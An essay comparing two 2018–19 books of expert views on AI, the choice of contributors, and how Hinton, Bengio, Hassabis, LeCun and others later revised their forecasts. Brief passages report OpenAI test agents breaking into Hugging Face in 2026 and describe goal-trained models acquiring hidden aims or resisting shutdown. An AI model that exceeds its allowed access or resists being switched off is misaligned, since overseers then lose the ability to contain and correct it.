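The book gives almost no dates for AI's future, though *Foreign Affairs*, also quoted by Brockman, called it "a fascinating map of AI's likely future". Pinker and Deutsch give no year for AGI and no numerical probability of disaster, and neither do Dennett and Gopnik in the magazine versions of their essays. The table of contents has a sentence from each of the twenty-five essays, and none of those sentences contains a year or a percentage. The table below lists the closest thing to a forecast from each of nine contributors.

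| Contributor | Nearest thing to a forecast | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | A runaway process would "likely kill everyone" | The chance that one begins, and when |
| Russell | People "may face" superintelligent machines with conflicting objectives | How likely this is, and when |
| Hillis | Corporate AI will become more powerful than nation states | When |
| Wilczek | The advantages of natural intelligence appear transient | How long they will last |
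| Deutsch | Digital immortality may come sooner than AGI | The date of either |
| Dennett | AGI is possible in principle, but the gap is "still huge" | How fast the gap is closing |
| Pinker | Current systems are nowhere near general intelligence | Whether and when this will change |
| Gopnik | No match for a four-year-old until researchers solve the problem of learning | When they will solve it |
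| Wolfram | Human immortality is inevitable | When |

Some contributors were a little more definite elsewhere. A few weeks after the book came out, Gopnik (2019) wrote in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out* that neither immortality nor the end of the world seemed very likely, "at least in the near future". Deutsch and Siskin summarised a talk in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* in which Deutsch said that AGI was inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign it was imminent.

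The essay format gave Pinker room for five separate objections, but no interviewer asked him whether a machine that understood an instruction would necessarily follow it, the question he most needed to answer. Deutsch had room to argue from prehistoric campfires to human rights for machines. In an interview, he would probably have had to state his conclusion, that AGIs are people, without most of the argument for it.

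## The contributors: who was asked and who was not

Ford and Brockman published the views of 45 people between them, and only three, Judea Pearl, Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, appear in both books. All three were well known long before 2012, and none of them worked mainly on deep learning. Ford wanted the people who had done most to shape current AI research. Brockman asked scientists, writers and artists from a circle he had been building for decades to think about AI.

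### Ford's 23 interviewees

Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, and the publisher's description of Ford's book give the jobs the interviewees held. The last column of the table shows who was designing AI systems in 2018, though some cases are a matter of judgement. Pearl is a doubtful case because he worked on the mathematics of cause and effect rather than on finished systems. Marcus had already sold his machine learning company.

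| Interviewee | Field | Main post in 2018 | Country | Designing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | University of Montreal | Canada | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | General AI research | UC Berkeley | US | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | University of Toronto; Google | Canada | Yes |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | University of Oxford | UK | No |
| Yann LeCun | Deep learning | New York University; Facebook | US | Yes |
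| Fei-Fei Li | Computer vision | Stanford; Google | US | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Deep learning, AGI | DeepMind | UK | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Deep learning | Landing AI; AI Fund | US | Yes |
| Rana el Kaliouby | Emotion recognition | Affectiva | US | Yes |
| Ray Kurzweil | Language software | Google | US | Yes |
| Daniela Rus | Robotics | MIT | US | Yes |
| James Manyika | Economic effects of AI | McKinsey | US | No |
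| Gary Marcus | Psychology | New York University | US | No |
| Barbara Grosz | Language | Harvard | US | Yes |
| Judea Pearl | Probability and causality | UCLA | US | Arguable |
| Jeffrey Dean | Deep learning | Google | US | Yes |
| Daphne Koller | Probabilistic AI, biology | Insitro | US | Yes |
| David Ferrucci | Language | Elemental Cognition | US | Yes |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | Rethink Robotics | US | Yes |
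| Cynthia Breazeal | Social robots | MIT | US | Yes |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | Cognitive science | MIT | US | Yes |
| Oren Etzioni | General AI research | Allen Institute for AI | US | Yes |
| Bryan Johnson | Brain interfaces | Kernel | US | No |

Nineteen of Ford's 23 interviewees worked in the United States, two in Canada and two in Britain. They came from many more countries, including China, Egypt, Israel, Romania and what is now Zimbabwe. Six of them, or 26 percent, were women. In his introduction, Ford cited a study estimating that about 12 percent of leading machine learning researchers were women, which is about half the share in his book.

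Seven of the 23 interviewees had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis, Hinton, Kurzweil, Dean and Li still worked there when Ford interviewed them, while Ng and Koller had left. Including LeCun, who was at Facebook, six interviewees held posts at very large technology companies. Twelve of the 23 were university professors, including three of those six.

In 2018, then, a leader in AI was usually a professor or the head of a company's research group. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was the only person on Ford's list in charge of a large laboratory set up to build AGI, and Ford called it the biggest and best-funded effort of that kind. Ferrucci had a related aim at Elemental Cognition, but it was a start-up. The other founders on the list mostly sold narrower products, such as software that recognizes facial expressions or machine learning for drug discovery.

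Ford also divided his guests by their attitude to deep learning. He named seven as leaders in it: Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ng, Li, Dean and Hassabis. He described most of the others as agnostics or even critics, who regarded it as one tool among several. This mix made for better arguments, but it did not reflect the balance of opinion in the field, because deep learning dominated AI research by 2018 and its specialists were outnumbered two to one among Ford's guests.

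Ford chose some contributors to address particular topics rather than for their research. He wrote that he turned to Manyika to go deeper into the effect of AI on jobs, and he had invited Bostrom specifically to cover the alignment problem. Bostrom's inclusion therefore shows that Ford took the subject seriously, not how many researchers did.

Ford also hoped that young people considering a career in AI would find the interviewees' "varied paths to prominence" inspiring. That purpose favoured people whose careers in AI had gone well, and gave him little reason to look for researchers who had left the field or come to regret their work.

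### Ford's defence of his list

Ford admitted that any such selection was subjective, but argued that nearly anyone with a deep knowledge of AI, if asked for the most important minds in contemporary research, would produce a list that "substantially overlaps" with his. Raschka, who works in machine learning, gives this some support. He called the interviewees some of the best-known researchers in the field and liked the mix of academia and industry. But he was approving a list he had already seen, which is weaker evidence than if he had written his own and it had matched.

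Prizes are a more independent test of Ford's selection. In 2018 Pearl was the only one of the 23 to hold the Turing Award, which Ford compared to a Nobel Prize for computer science. Four months after the book came out, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received the award together for their work on neural networks. Ford had picked all three before the announcement, though by then they were an obvious choice.

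Ford's selection overlaps less with the winners of an award that the field's own researchers give. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the oldest meetings in the field, gives an award for a career of outstanding research. Its four winners from 2015 to 2018 were Barbara Grosz, Michael Jordan, Andrew Barto and Jitendra Malik, and Ford interviewed only Grosz. Barto is a surprising omission, because he and Richard Sutton, who isn't in the book either, had developed much of modern reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaGo. Four winners are too few to give a reliable rate of overlap, but they show that Ford could have assembled a different panel of similar standing.

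Another expert could have replaced only five of the 18 people who gave Ford a date and still got a quite different median. If newcomers who all said 2040 or earlier had replaced the five people with the latest dates, the median would have fallen from 2093 to 2054. If newcomers who all said 2200 or later had replaced the five with the earliest dates, it would have risen to 2143. These are the extremes, and a real change of five names would probably have moved the median much less. Still, Ford's defence is about whether he found important people, and two lists of important people can give quite different forecasts.

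### Brockman's 25 essayists

The publisher of *Possible Minds* said its contributors had been thinking about AI "for most of their careers", which is hard to believe given the jobs Brockman lists for them in the table of contents.

| Essayist | Field | Main post | Country | Designing AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Lloyd | Physics | MIT | US | No |
| Judea Pearl | Probability and causality | UCLA | US | Arguable |
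| Stuart Russell | General AI research | UC Berkeley | US | Yes |
| George Dyson | History of technology | Independent | US | No |
| Daniel Dennett | Philosophy | Tufts | US | No |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | MIT (emeritus) | US | Yes |
| Frank Wilczek | Physics | MIT | US | No |
| Max Tegmark | Physics, AI research | MIT | US | Arguable |
| Jaan Tallinn | Software, investment | Independent | Estonia | No |
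| Steven Pinker | Psychology | Harvard | US | No |
| David Deutsch | Physics | University of Oxford | UK | No |
| Tom Griffiths | Cognitive science | Princeton | US | Yes |
| Anca Dragan | Robotics | UC Berkeley | US | Yes |
| Chris Anderson | Robotics, journalism | 3DR | US | Arguable |
| David Kaiser | History of science, physics | MIT | US | No |
| Neil Gershenfeld | Physics | MIT | US | No |
| Danny Hillis | Computer design | University of Southern California | US | No |
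| Venki Ramakrishnan | Biology | Laboratory of Molecular Biology, Cambridge | UK | No |
| Alex Pentland | Computational social science | MIT | US | No |
| Hans Ulrich Obrist | Art | Serpentine Gallery | UK | No |
| Alison Gopnik | Psychology | UC Berkeley | US | No |
| Peter Galison | History of science | Harvard | US | No |
| George Church | Genetics | Harvard | US | No |
| Caroline Jones | Art history | MIT | US | No |
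| Stephen Wolfram | Software | Wolfram Research | US | Yes |

Only five of the 25 contributors to Possible Minds clearly designed AI systems, or eight counting the doubtful cases, compared with 18 or 19 of the 23 people Ford interviewed. Five were physicists, and five more were historians or worked in art. Ramakrishnan was president of the Royal Society. Contributors from outside AI may have excellent ideas about what intelligent machines would mean for society, but their views are not evidence of what AI researchers thought.

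None of the 25 contributors to Possible Minds worked mainly on deep learning or for a large technology company. Pearl and Gopnik could therefore criticise deep learning without a reply in the book from anyone who had developed it. Ford's book is much better on this subject because Hinton and LeCun were there to reply.

Eight of the 25 essayists, about a third, had posts at MIT, counting Brooks, who had retired from his. Including Church, who had a joint Harvard-MIT professorship, would make nine. Twenty-one of the 25 worked in the United States, almost exactly the same share as in Ford's book. Three of the essayists were women. The Hong Kong review also called the book's perspective overwhelmingly male, and described the essays by Jones, Dragan and Gopnik as some of the most illuminating.

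### A literary agent and his circle

Brockman's list makes more sense as a list of authors. His table of contents credits 23 of the 25 contributors, all except Tallinn and Dragan, with at least one book. Many of the books are popular science, which was the speciality of his literary agency, Brockman, Inc.

Brockman ran the agency alongside Edge. In 2019, BuzzFeed News described Edge's contributors as a mix of authors he represented and other well-known figures in science and technology. Edge listed more than 900 contributors, 80 percent of them men. A random selection of essayists from that list would have included about five women on average, so *Possible Minds* was slightly more male than Edge's contributors as a whole.

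In The New Republic's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Intellectual Enabler*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov describes the agency as one of its clients. He thought it would have been much less powerful without Edge, because Brockman became more valuable to everyone as the scientists, artists and billionaires he introduced began to deal with each other directly. Morozov said clients were under no pressure to take part in Edge. He answered its annual question from 2010 to 2013, then stopped because Brockman insisted on keeping politics out of the replies. Such a rule tends to put off the writers most interested in the politics of technology. Several essayists did write about politics, but Brockman did not recruit a full-time critic of the technology industry.

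At least three of the essayists, Pinker, Dennett and Wilczek, were Brockman's clients. Pinker told Scientific American that Brockman was his literary agent, and The New Republic names both Pinker and Dennett as clients. Epstein Exposed's *Brockman, Inc. Frankfurt 2016 Hotlist* (2025) reproduces a catalogue of books that Brockman's agency was selling at the 2016 Frankfurt Book Fair, including new titles by Dennett and Wilczek. Penguin Press, which later published *Possible Minds*, had bought the American rights to Wilczek's book.

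The true number is probably higher, because the catalogue covers only the books on offer at one fair and would omit an author with nothing to sell that autumn. An older newspaper profile, Edge's *Nimble Deal-Maker For Stars Of Science*, describes a weekend at Brockman's country house where all but one of the authors were his clients. Other essayists had ties to him that fell short of representation, or may have. In *Agent Provocateur*, Korek (2016) mentions Obrist among the people Brockman had worked with but does not say he was a client.

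Brockman's contributors later faced questions about an Edge donor, Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had served a prison sentence for sex crimes. After Epstein was arrested again, BuzzFeed News examined the Edge Foundation's tax filings and found that foundations linked to him had supplied $638,000 of the nearly $857,000 in donations to Edge between 2001 and 2017. Book contracts covered Edge's basic running costs, but not the $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings. Epstein also funded a $100,000 prize that Edge gave to Deutsch, who said that the sponsor's name had meant nothing to him. Epstein's last recorded gift was in 2015, a year before the first meeting for *Possible Minds*. The filings contain no sign that he paid for the book, but they show that his money had helped to maintain the social circle from which Brockman drew contributors.

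Brockman openly preferred a small elite. Whole Earth Redux's *Reality as They Made It* quotes him as saying that "a tiny minority" did "the significant thinking for everyone else". He was also open about inviting people from outside the subject. He told the Hong Kong magazine that he had arranged a dinner in London so that Hassabis could talk to Deutsch about what was happening in AI. The ten or so guests included the novelist Ian McEwan and the film director Terry Gilliam, and Brockman said many of them had "nothing to do with computing" but a lot to say about reality. Deutsch wrote an essay for the book and Hassabis did not, so *Possible Minds* contains Deutsch's case against the usual way of training AI but no reply from Hassabis, whose company was using that method to pursue AGI.

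### Missing people

No one from OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 to build AGI, contributed to either book. In hindsight this is the most important gap, and there were reasons to notice it at the time. In his interview with Ford, Bengio twice listed OpenAI among the laboratories doing promising work with software agents in virtual worlds. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, had been one of the graduate students behind the 2012 image recognition victory. In June 2018, while Ford was still conducting interviews, OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models. Neither book has a contributor who was working on those models and could explain why OpenAI thought they were worth enlarging.

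Ford could not have been expected to know which laboratory would matter most. OpenAI was then less than three years old and much smaller than DeepMind. Elon Musk had helped to found it, but Ford placed him among the prominent public figures who had issued warnings without being "actual AI experts".

Hassabis is the only contributor to either book who heads one of the largest AI developers in 2026. Neither book includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg, or Dario Amodei, who was a researcher at OpenAI in 2018 and now runs Anthropic. Ford did speak at length with LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Zuckerberg's company.

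Nobody in either book was based in China or anywhere else in Asia. Ford named Baidu and Tencent among the companies that had invested heavily in deep learning, and he asked his guests whether China might take the lead, but he asked only people in North America and Britain. Ng had worked for Baidu and Li had been born in China, so they could speak from some experience, but they could not replace someone then running a laboratory in Beijing. The omission may also have affected the poll, since in the 2016 survey researchers educated in Asia gave much earlier dates than North Americans did.

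Full-time specialists in AI risk were almost as scarce. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was the only one of the 45 whose main job was to study such dangers. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute but also a physics professor, and Dragan helped lead Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI while doing research on robots. Neither book has a contributor from MIRI or from the safety teams that DeepMind and OpenAI had already set up. As a result, Russell and Bostrom had to explain most of the technical case for concern, and readers learned little about the safety experiments that younger researchers had begun to run.

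Neither editor is known to have published the names of people who turned him down. Someone may be missing because Ford never thought of them, because they were too busy, or because their employer preferred them not to speak. Each reason would bias the books differently, and readers can't tell from the finished lists of contributors which one applies.

### Which experts the books can represent

Without Bostrom, Manyika and Johnson, Ford's list fairly represents senior, celebrated AI researchers who worked in North America or Britain and were willing to talk to a popular author. The interviews are especially useful for understanding their reasons, because Ford asked people with opposed views similar questions in the same six months. The list doesn't represent the thousands of less famous researchers who were writing most of the papers, and it is a particularly poor guide to opinion inside the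 laboratories trying hardest to build AGI.

Ford's interviews therefore can't support the claim that experts in 2018 expected AGI in about eighty years, or any statement that a certain percentage of them dismissed the danger. His sample is also too small for percentages. If he had chosen 23 researchers at random and 12 had shared an opinion, the share in the whole field could easily have been anywhere between a third and 70 percent. He did not choose them at random, so the uncertainty is larger, by an amount no formula can calculate.

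Showing that an opinion existed at all takes much less evidence. However the contributors were chosen, Russell's example alone is enough to refute the claim, often made in 2018, that fear of superintelligence came from celebrities and not from anyone who understood AI. Ford pointed out that Musk, Stephen Hawking and Henry Kissinger were not experts in the field, but Russell was co-author of its leading textbook, and he defended the concern in both books.

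Brockman's list represents successful writers on science and ideas, mostly American professors, with links to one literary agent. Few people would mean this group when they refer to AI experts. *Possible Minds* is a good record of the arguments about AI that such people thought worth making in 2018. Tallinn, Tegmark, Russell and Dragan all had ties to organisations concerned with the risks of AI or worked directly on the problem, so about one essayist in six already had that interest. This proportion reflects whom Brockman knew and invited, and does not measure the level of concern among AI researchers or scientists generally.

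## What the same people said afterwards

Neither book's contributors can represent the whole field, but readers can compare what the same people said at different dates. The traits that made Geoffrey Hinton an unusual researcher in 2018 were still there in 2026, so they can't explain why his statements changed.

A person's timeline and their view of the danger can also change separately. Yann LeCun now seems to expect AGI decades earlier than he told Ford, but he is no more worried about it.

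### Hinton

Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto when Ford interviewed him. He thought a machine would pass a two-hour Turing test in 10 to 100 years, with only a very small chance of that happening by the end of the 2020s. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian report of his interview with The Guardian. That May, he said he expected AI to overtake people in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

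By November 2026 he had shortened this to between three and ten years, or 2029 to 2036, as the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported from the American television programme *Firing Line*. The new range falls at the early end of the one he gave Ford, 2028 to 2118. The dates alone understate how far he moved, because his target also became harder. In 2018 the machine only had to pass for a person in conversation, and in 2026 it had to be more intelligent than one.

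One reason was that Hinton had come to think fewer ingredients were missing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known. Five years earlier, Hinton had counted reasoning and a general form of unsupervised learning among the missing ones.

Hinton also argued that digital machines have an advantage over brains because they can pass knowledge to one another far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. Bengio summarises the argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and credits it to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Hinton had already told Ford that AI systems would share what they learned, but by 2023 he saw this as a reason to think that machines would quickly pull ahead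 of people once they had caught up.

His estimates of the danger are harder to compare. In December 2024 he put the risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). On *Firing Line* he endorsed other researchers' estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, his earlier estimate would imply only about 3 to 7 percent over ten years, so the later one would be a clear increase. But someone who expects superintelligence within a decade might place most of the thirty-year risk in that decade, and could then give both estimates without having changed their mind.

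Jensen Huang of Nvidia said a 10 percent figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, like the dates in Ford's poll, but a confident estimate of zero would also be a personal judgement.

Hinton's warnings became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September he told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, as NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". In his Guardian interview he compared it instead to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and warned that a Chernobyl would follow that year or the next.

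In November some reports linked Hinton to an even shorter timeline. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, but that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was saying it might happen in the next 18 months. Hinton called this "terrifying" and planned to tell European Union leaders about it in Dublin. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) put another of Christiano's estimates, a loss of human control within three years, in a headline about Hinton. Hinton's own range, given on television at about the same time, was three to ten years.

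He told The Guardian that he was not a doomsayer and that AI could lead to a wonderful future, although humanity might have been better off without it. He wants developers to prove to an independent body that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must.

When Hinton introduced Christiano at a lecture in Toronto, he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". Hinton feared that an intelligent machine might not want what people want. Steven Pinker had used much the same distinction to argue against alarm, concluding that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate people.

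### Bengio

Bengio has explained his change of mind in unusual detail. He had refused to give Ford a date because nobody had a clue. In his Senate testimony of July 2023, he recalled having thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, and in the blog post that followed, "decades to centuries". These memories don't quite match each other or the interview, and he may have remembered his old opinion as more definite than it was. The blog post also gave his new estimate of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90 percent confidence.

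He already knew the argument that AI could be dangerous. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the alignment problem, and understood its reasoning, but he still believed that AI research was good for society on balance. Human-level AI seemed very distant, and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. He had told Ford that computers had trouble understanding text unless it was tied to images or objects. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying to add to neural networks for years. Yet he thought its designers had probably changed little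 except the amount of computing power, training and data. In 2018 he had pictured the remaining problems as a series of hills to climb, and GPT-4 seemed to show progress on one of them without a new idea.

Yoshua Bengio's timeline changed before his view of the danger did. He signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this painful, and in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* he compares it to being told that you have been building a bomb when you thought you were doing good. But he objected to a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never said this.

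Bengio (2026) later gave a less flattering explanation for his earlier calm. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. People rarely invent admissions that make them look worse, so this one deserves some weight. But it also helped him persuade employees of the leading AI companies to question their own reasons for staying, which was his purpose.

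Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, according to digidai's *The Montreal Pivot* (2025). The report is a review of the evidence on AI risks by many experts, so it is a poor guide to his personal forecasts. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

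LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. He argues that companies train their models to achieve goals, which can lead the models to acquire hidden aims or resist being switched off. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world, with probabilities attached. It could also supervise more powerful systems, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). The proposal resembles Daniel Dennett's advice to build intelligent tools rather than artificial agents, though Dennett was mainly worried about conscious agents.

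This work has made Bengio more hopeful. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but had since become confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. That September, however, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported. In his October letter he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI under human control, but also that the companies' safety efforts were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race.

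These statements are consistent if he is confident that safe AI is possible but doubts that the companies will build it. His confidence is also part of an appeal for support. The letter announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and it asked readers to join the effort.

Some critics think Bengio looks too far ahead. One, quoted in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, complained that Bengio placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away and passed over the fake videos already affecting public debate. In *Possible Minds*, Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint about priorities.

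### Hassabis

Demis Hassabis gave Ford milestones for AGI but no year, and said DeepMind was a long way from all of them. By June 2025 he was claiming that AGI would allow people to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, described this as a reduction from his earlier estimate of three to five years.

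Part of such a cut comes simply from time passing. If Hassabis had said "three to five years" in October 2025, he would have meant 2028 to 2030. A year later those dates would have been two to four years away, so his new forecast would move only the latest date, from 2030 to 2029. The much larger change was from giving no date in 2018 to giving one within a few years.

He has kept a demanding definition of AGI. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that he takes it to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and that he thought its first great effect might be on science, particularly physics. His forecast is worth hearing because he has better access than most people to unreleased systems. But he also runs a company whose stated goal is AGI, and predicting that AGI is near helps such a company attract staff and money.

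Hassabis took the risks seriously before he shortened his forecasts, since DeepMind already had a safety team in 2018. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In his October letter, Bengio complained that Hassabis and other company leaders had often spoken about the danger but done too little about it.

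### LeCun

LeCun told Ford that AGI might take 50 years, or perhaps 100. Bengio testified in 2023 that LeCun had since moved to a range of a few years to a couple of decades, but this is Bengio's account of a colleague who disagreed with him about much else. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, from LeCun's time at Meta, reports him as saying that human-level AI would probably take many years, if not a full decade. Together, the two reports suggest that he shortened his timeline by several decades.

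Yann LeCun himself was more cautious in 2026. In an April lecture, he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. He added that AI had always been harder than people thought (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His forecast rules out AGI by about 2031 but gives no latest date.

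His technical argument has hardly changed since he told Ford that machines must learn how the world works by observation, as babies do. He wants AI to have what he calls a world model. The model takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that will follow, so the machine can compare actions before it takes one.

He thinks large language models lack this ability because they learn mainly from text. At Brown he called the belief that they would reach human level "complete BS", and in July Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thought they were a dead end. He was a little milder in June, when he said better language models might be one path to more capable AI but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

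LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and became executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models. He now has a financial reason to say that language models will fail, but he held his main view years before AMI Labs existed, and he criticised language models while Meta was building them and employing him. According to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026), he told the Financial Times that staying at Meta had become politically difficult because the people it hired for its new superintelligence laboratory were devoted to language models.

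The Hugging Face break-in did not alarm LeCun. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said OpenAI's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the company for confining them so badly. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded".

LeCun's account of the agents is close to Russell's argument, in which a machine does harm because it pursues the objective people gave it. But LeCun thinks such failures are "totally preventable" with competent engineering, while Russell thinks the usual way of setting objectives becomes more dangerous as machines improve. LeCun does think existing agents could do harm. At Brown he said that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

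### The other contributors

Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark were worried before 2018 and have since campaigned openly. Tallinn and Tegmark helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark and Bengio all signed it. In October 2025 Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed the institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

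Nick Bostrom changed his emphasis more than his argument. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people would find meaning if AI went well and solved their practical problems. The book is weak evidence that he had become less worried, because a writer can explore a good outcome without thinking it has become more likely.

Gary Marcus remained doubtful about deep learning. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, which fits the 2050 date he had favoured in 2018. But he also signed the pause letter and, in May 2023, urged the US Senate to regulate AI. He feared that companies would release unreliable systems and that people would use them to spread falsehoods, neither of which requires AGI.

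Andrew Ng had long compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In April 2023 he and LeCun held an online discussion to argue against the pause. Oren Etzioni, who had also rejected alarm about superintelligence, founded a non-profit in 2024 to detect political deepfakes. Fei-Fei Li raised money to develop world models, a technical approach similar to LeCun's, but that doesn't show she shares his views on danger.

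Pinker was impressed in 2023 that ChatGPT could produce plausible prose without goals or any understanding of the world. This was a concession about what such programs could do, but it did not weaken his case against a takeover. In a 2025 article in the journal Science, Alison Gopnik and three colleagues argued that large models are cultural technologies, like writing or print, which help people use what others already know. She had reached a similar judgement about the limits of AI by studying children. Much of Ford's next book, *Rule of the Robots* (2021), was again about jobs, surveillance and other near-term effects.

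Most of these statements were made before those of Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and LeCun, and before the incidents of 2026. Anyone whose statement below predates those incidents may have changed their mind since.

| Contributor | View in 2018–19 | Later view | Date | Timeline | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 100 years to pass a long Turing test | Smarter than people in 3 to 10 years; over 10 percent risk of extinction | November 2026 | Much earlier | Much more worried |
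| Bengio | No date; existential risk a distant concern | "Losing control", but safe AI is possible | September and October 2026 | Much earlier, by 2023 | Much more worried, then more hopeful about a solution |
| Hassabis | Milestones, no year | AGI in 2 to 3 years | October 2026 | Now names a near date | Already concerned |
| LeCun | 50 years, perhaps 100 | Not within 5 years; no fear of extinction | April and October 2026 | Probably earlier | No change |
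| Russell | Within his children's lifetime; control a serious problem | Ban superintelligence until it is safe | October 2025 | Unclear | No change, but firmer demands |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence a grave risk | Explores life after success | 2024 | Unclear | Different emphasis |
| Ng | Probably beyond his lifetime; alarm premature | Opposed the pause | April 2023 | Unclear | No change |
| Li | No public date in the poll | Building world models | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
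| Marcus | Most likely 2050 | Bet against AGI by 2029; wanted regulation | 2022 and 2023 | No change | More worried, mainly about misuse |
| Etzioni | Rejected alarm about superintelligence | Worked against deepfakes | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear; present harms a priority |
| Tegmark | Deeply concerned | Campaigned for a pause | March 2023 | Unclear | No change, but firmer demands |
| Tallinn | A runaway process would probably kill everyone | Campaigned for a pause | March 2023 | Unclear | No change |
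| Pinker | Fear of a takeover is confused | Impressed by ChatGPT's prose | 2023 | None given | No change known |
| Gopnik | No match for a four-year-old | Large models are cultural technologies | 2025 | None given | No change |
| Ford | AGI risk speculative but worth a hearing | Stressed near-term effects | 2021 | Unclear | No clear change |

### Why some people changed their minds

New evidence best explains why Bengio shortened his timeline. He named the systems that changed his mind, said what he had expected of them and said he reached his new view several months after first using ChatGPT. Russell's book had given him the argument for danger years earlier without changing his timeline. The large surveys of AI researchers also fit this explanation, since their 50 percent date barely moved until after ChatGPT's release.

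The evidence did not settle the question of danger, however. LeCun saw the same systems and was not alarmed, though Bengio thought LeCun had also shortened his timeline. A person's view of the danger also depends on whether they expect engineers to find and correct faults in time. ChatGPT provided little evidence about that. The events of 2026 provided more, but LeCun and Hinton interpreted them in opposite ways.

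A change of employer explains less than it first appears to. Hinton spoke more freely after leaving Google, but he was already concerned and left so that he could speak. Bengio was a professor in Montreal both in 2018 and when he changed his mind. LeCun left a large company without changing his opinion. An employer may still affect what people are willing to publish. Hinton worked for Google when Ford interviewed him, so his printed answers may have been milder than his private ones.

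Bengio, Hassabis, LeCun and Hinton now have roles that can make it harder for them to change their minds again, whatever led them to their current views. Bengio raises money for safe AI, Hassabis leads a company trying to build AGI, and LeCun has investors who are betting against language models. Hinton told the makers of a documentary that his reputation had made him a spokesman and that he had a duty to use it.

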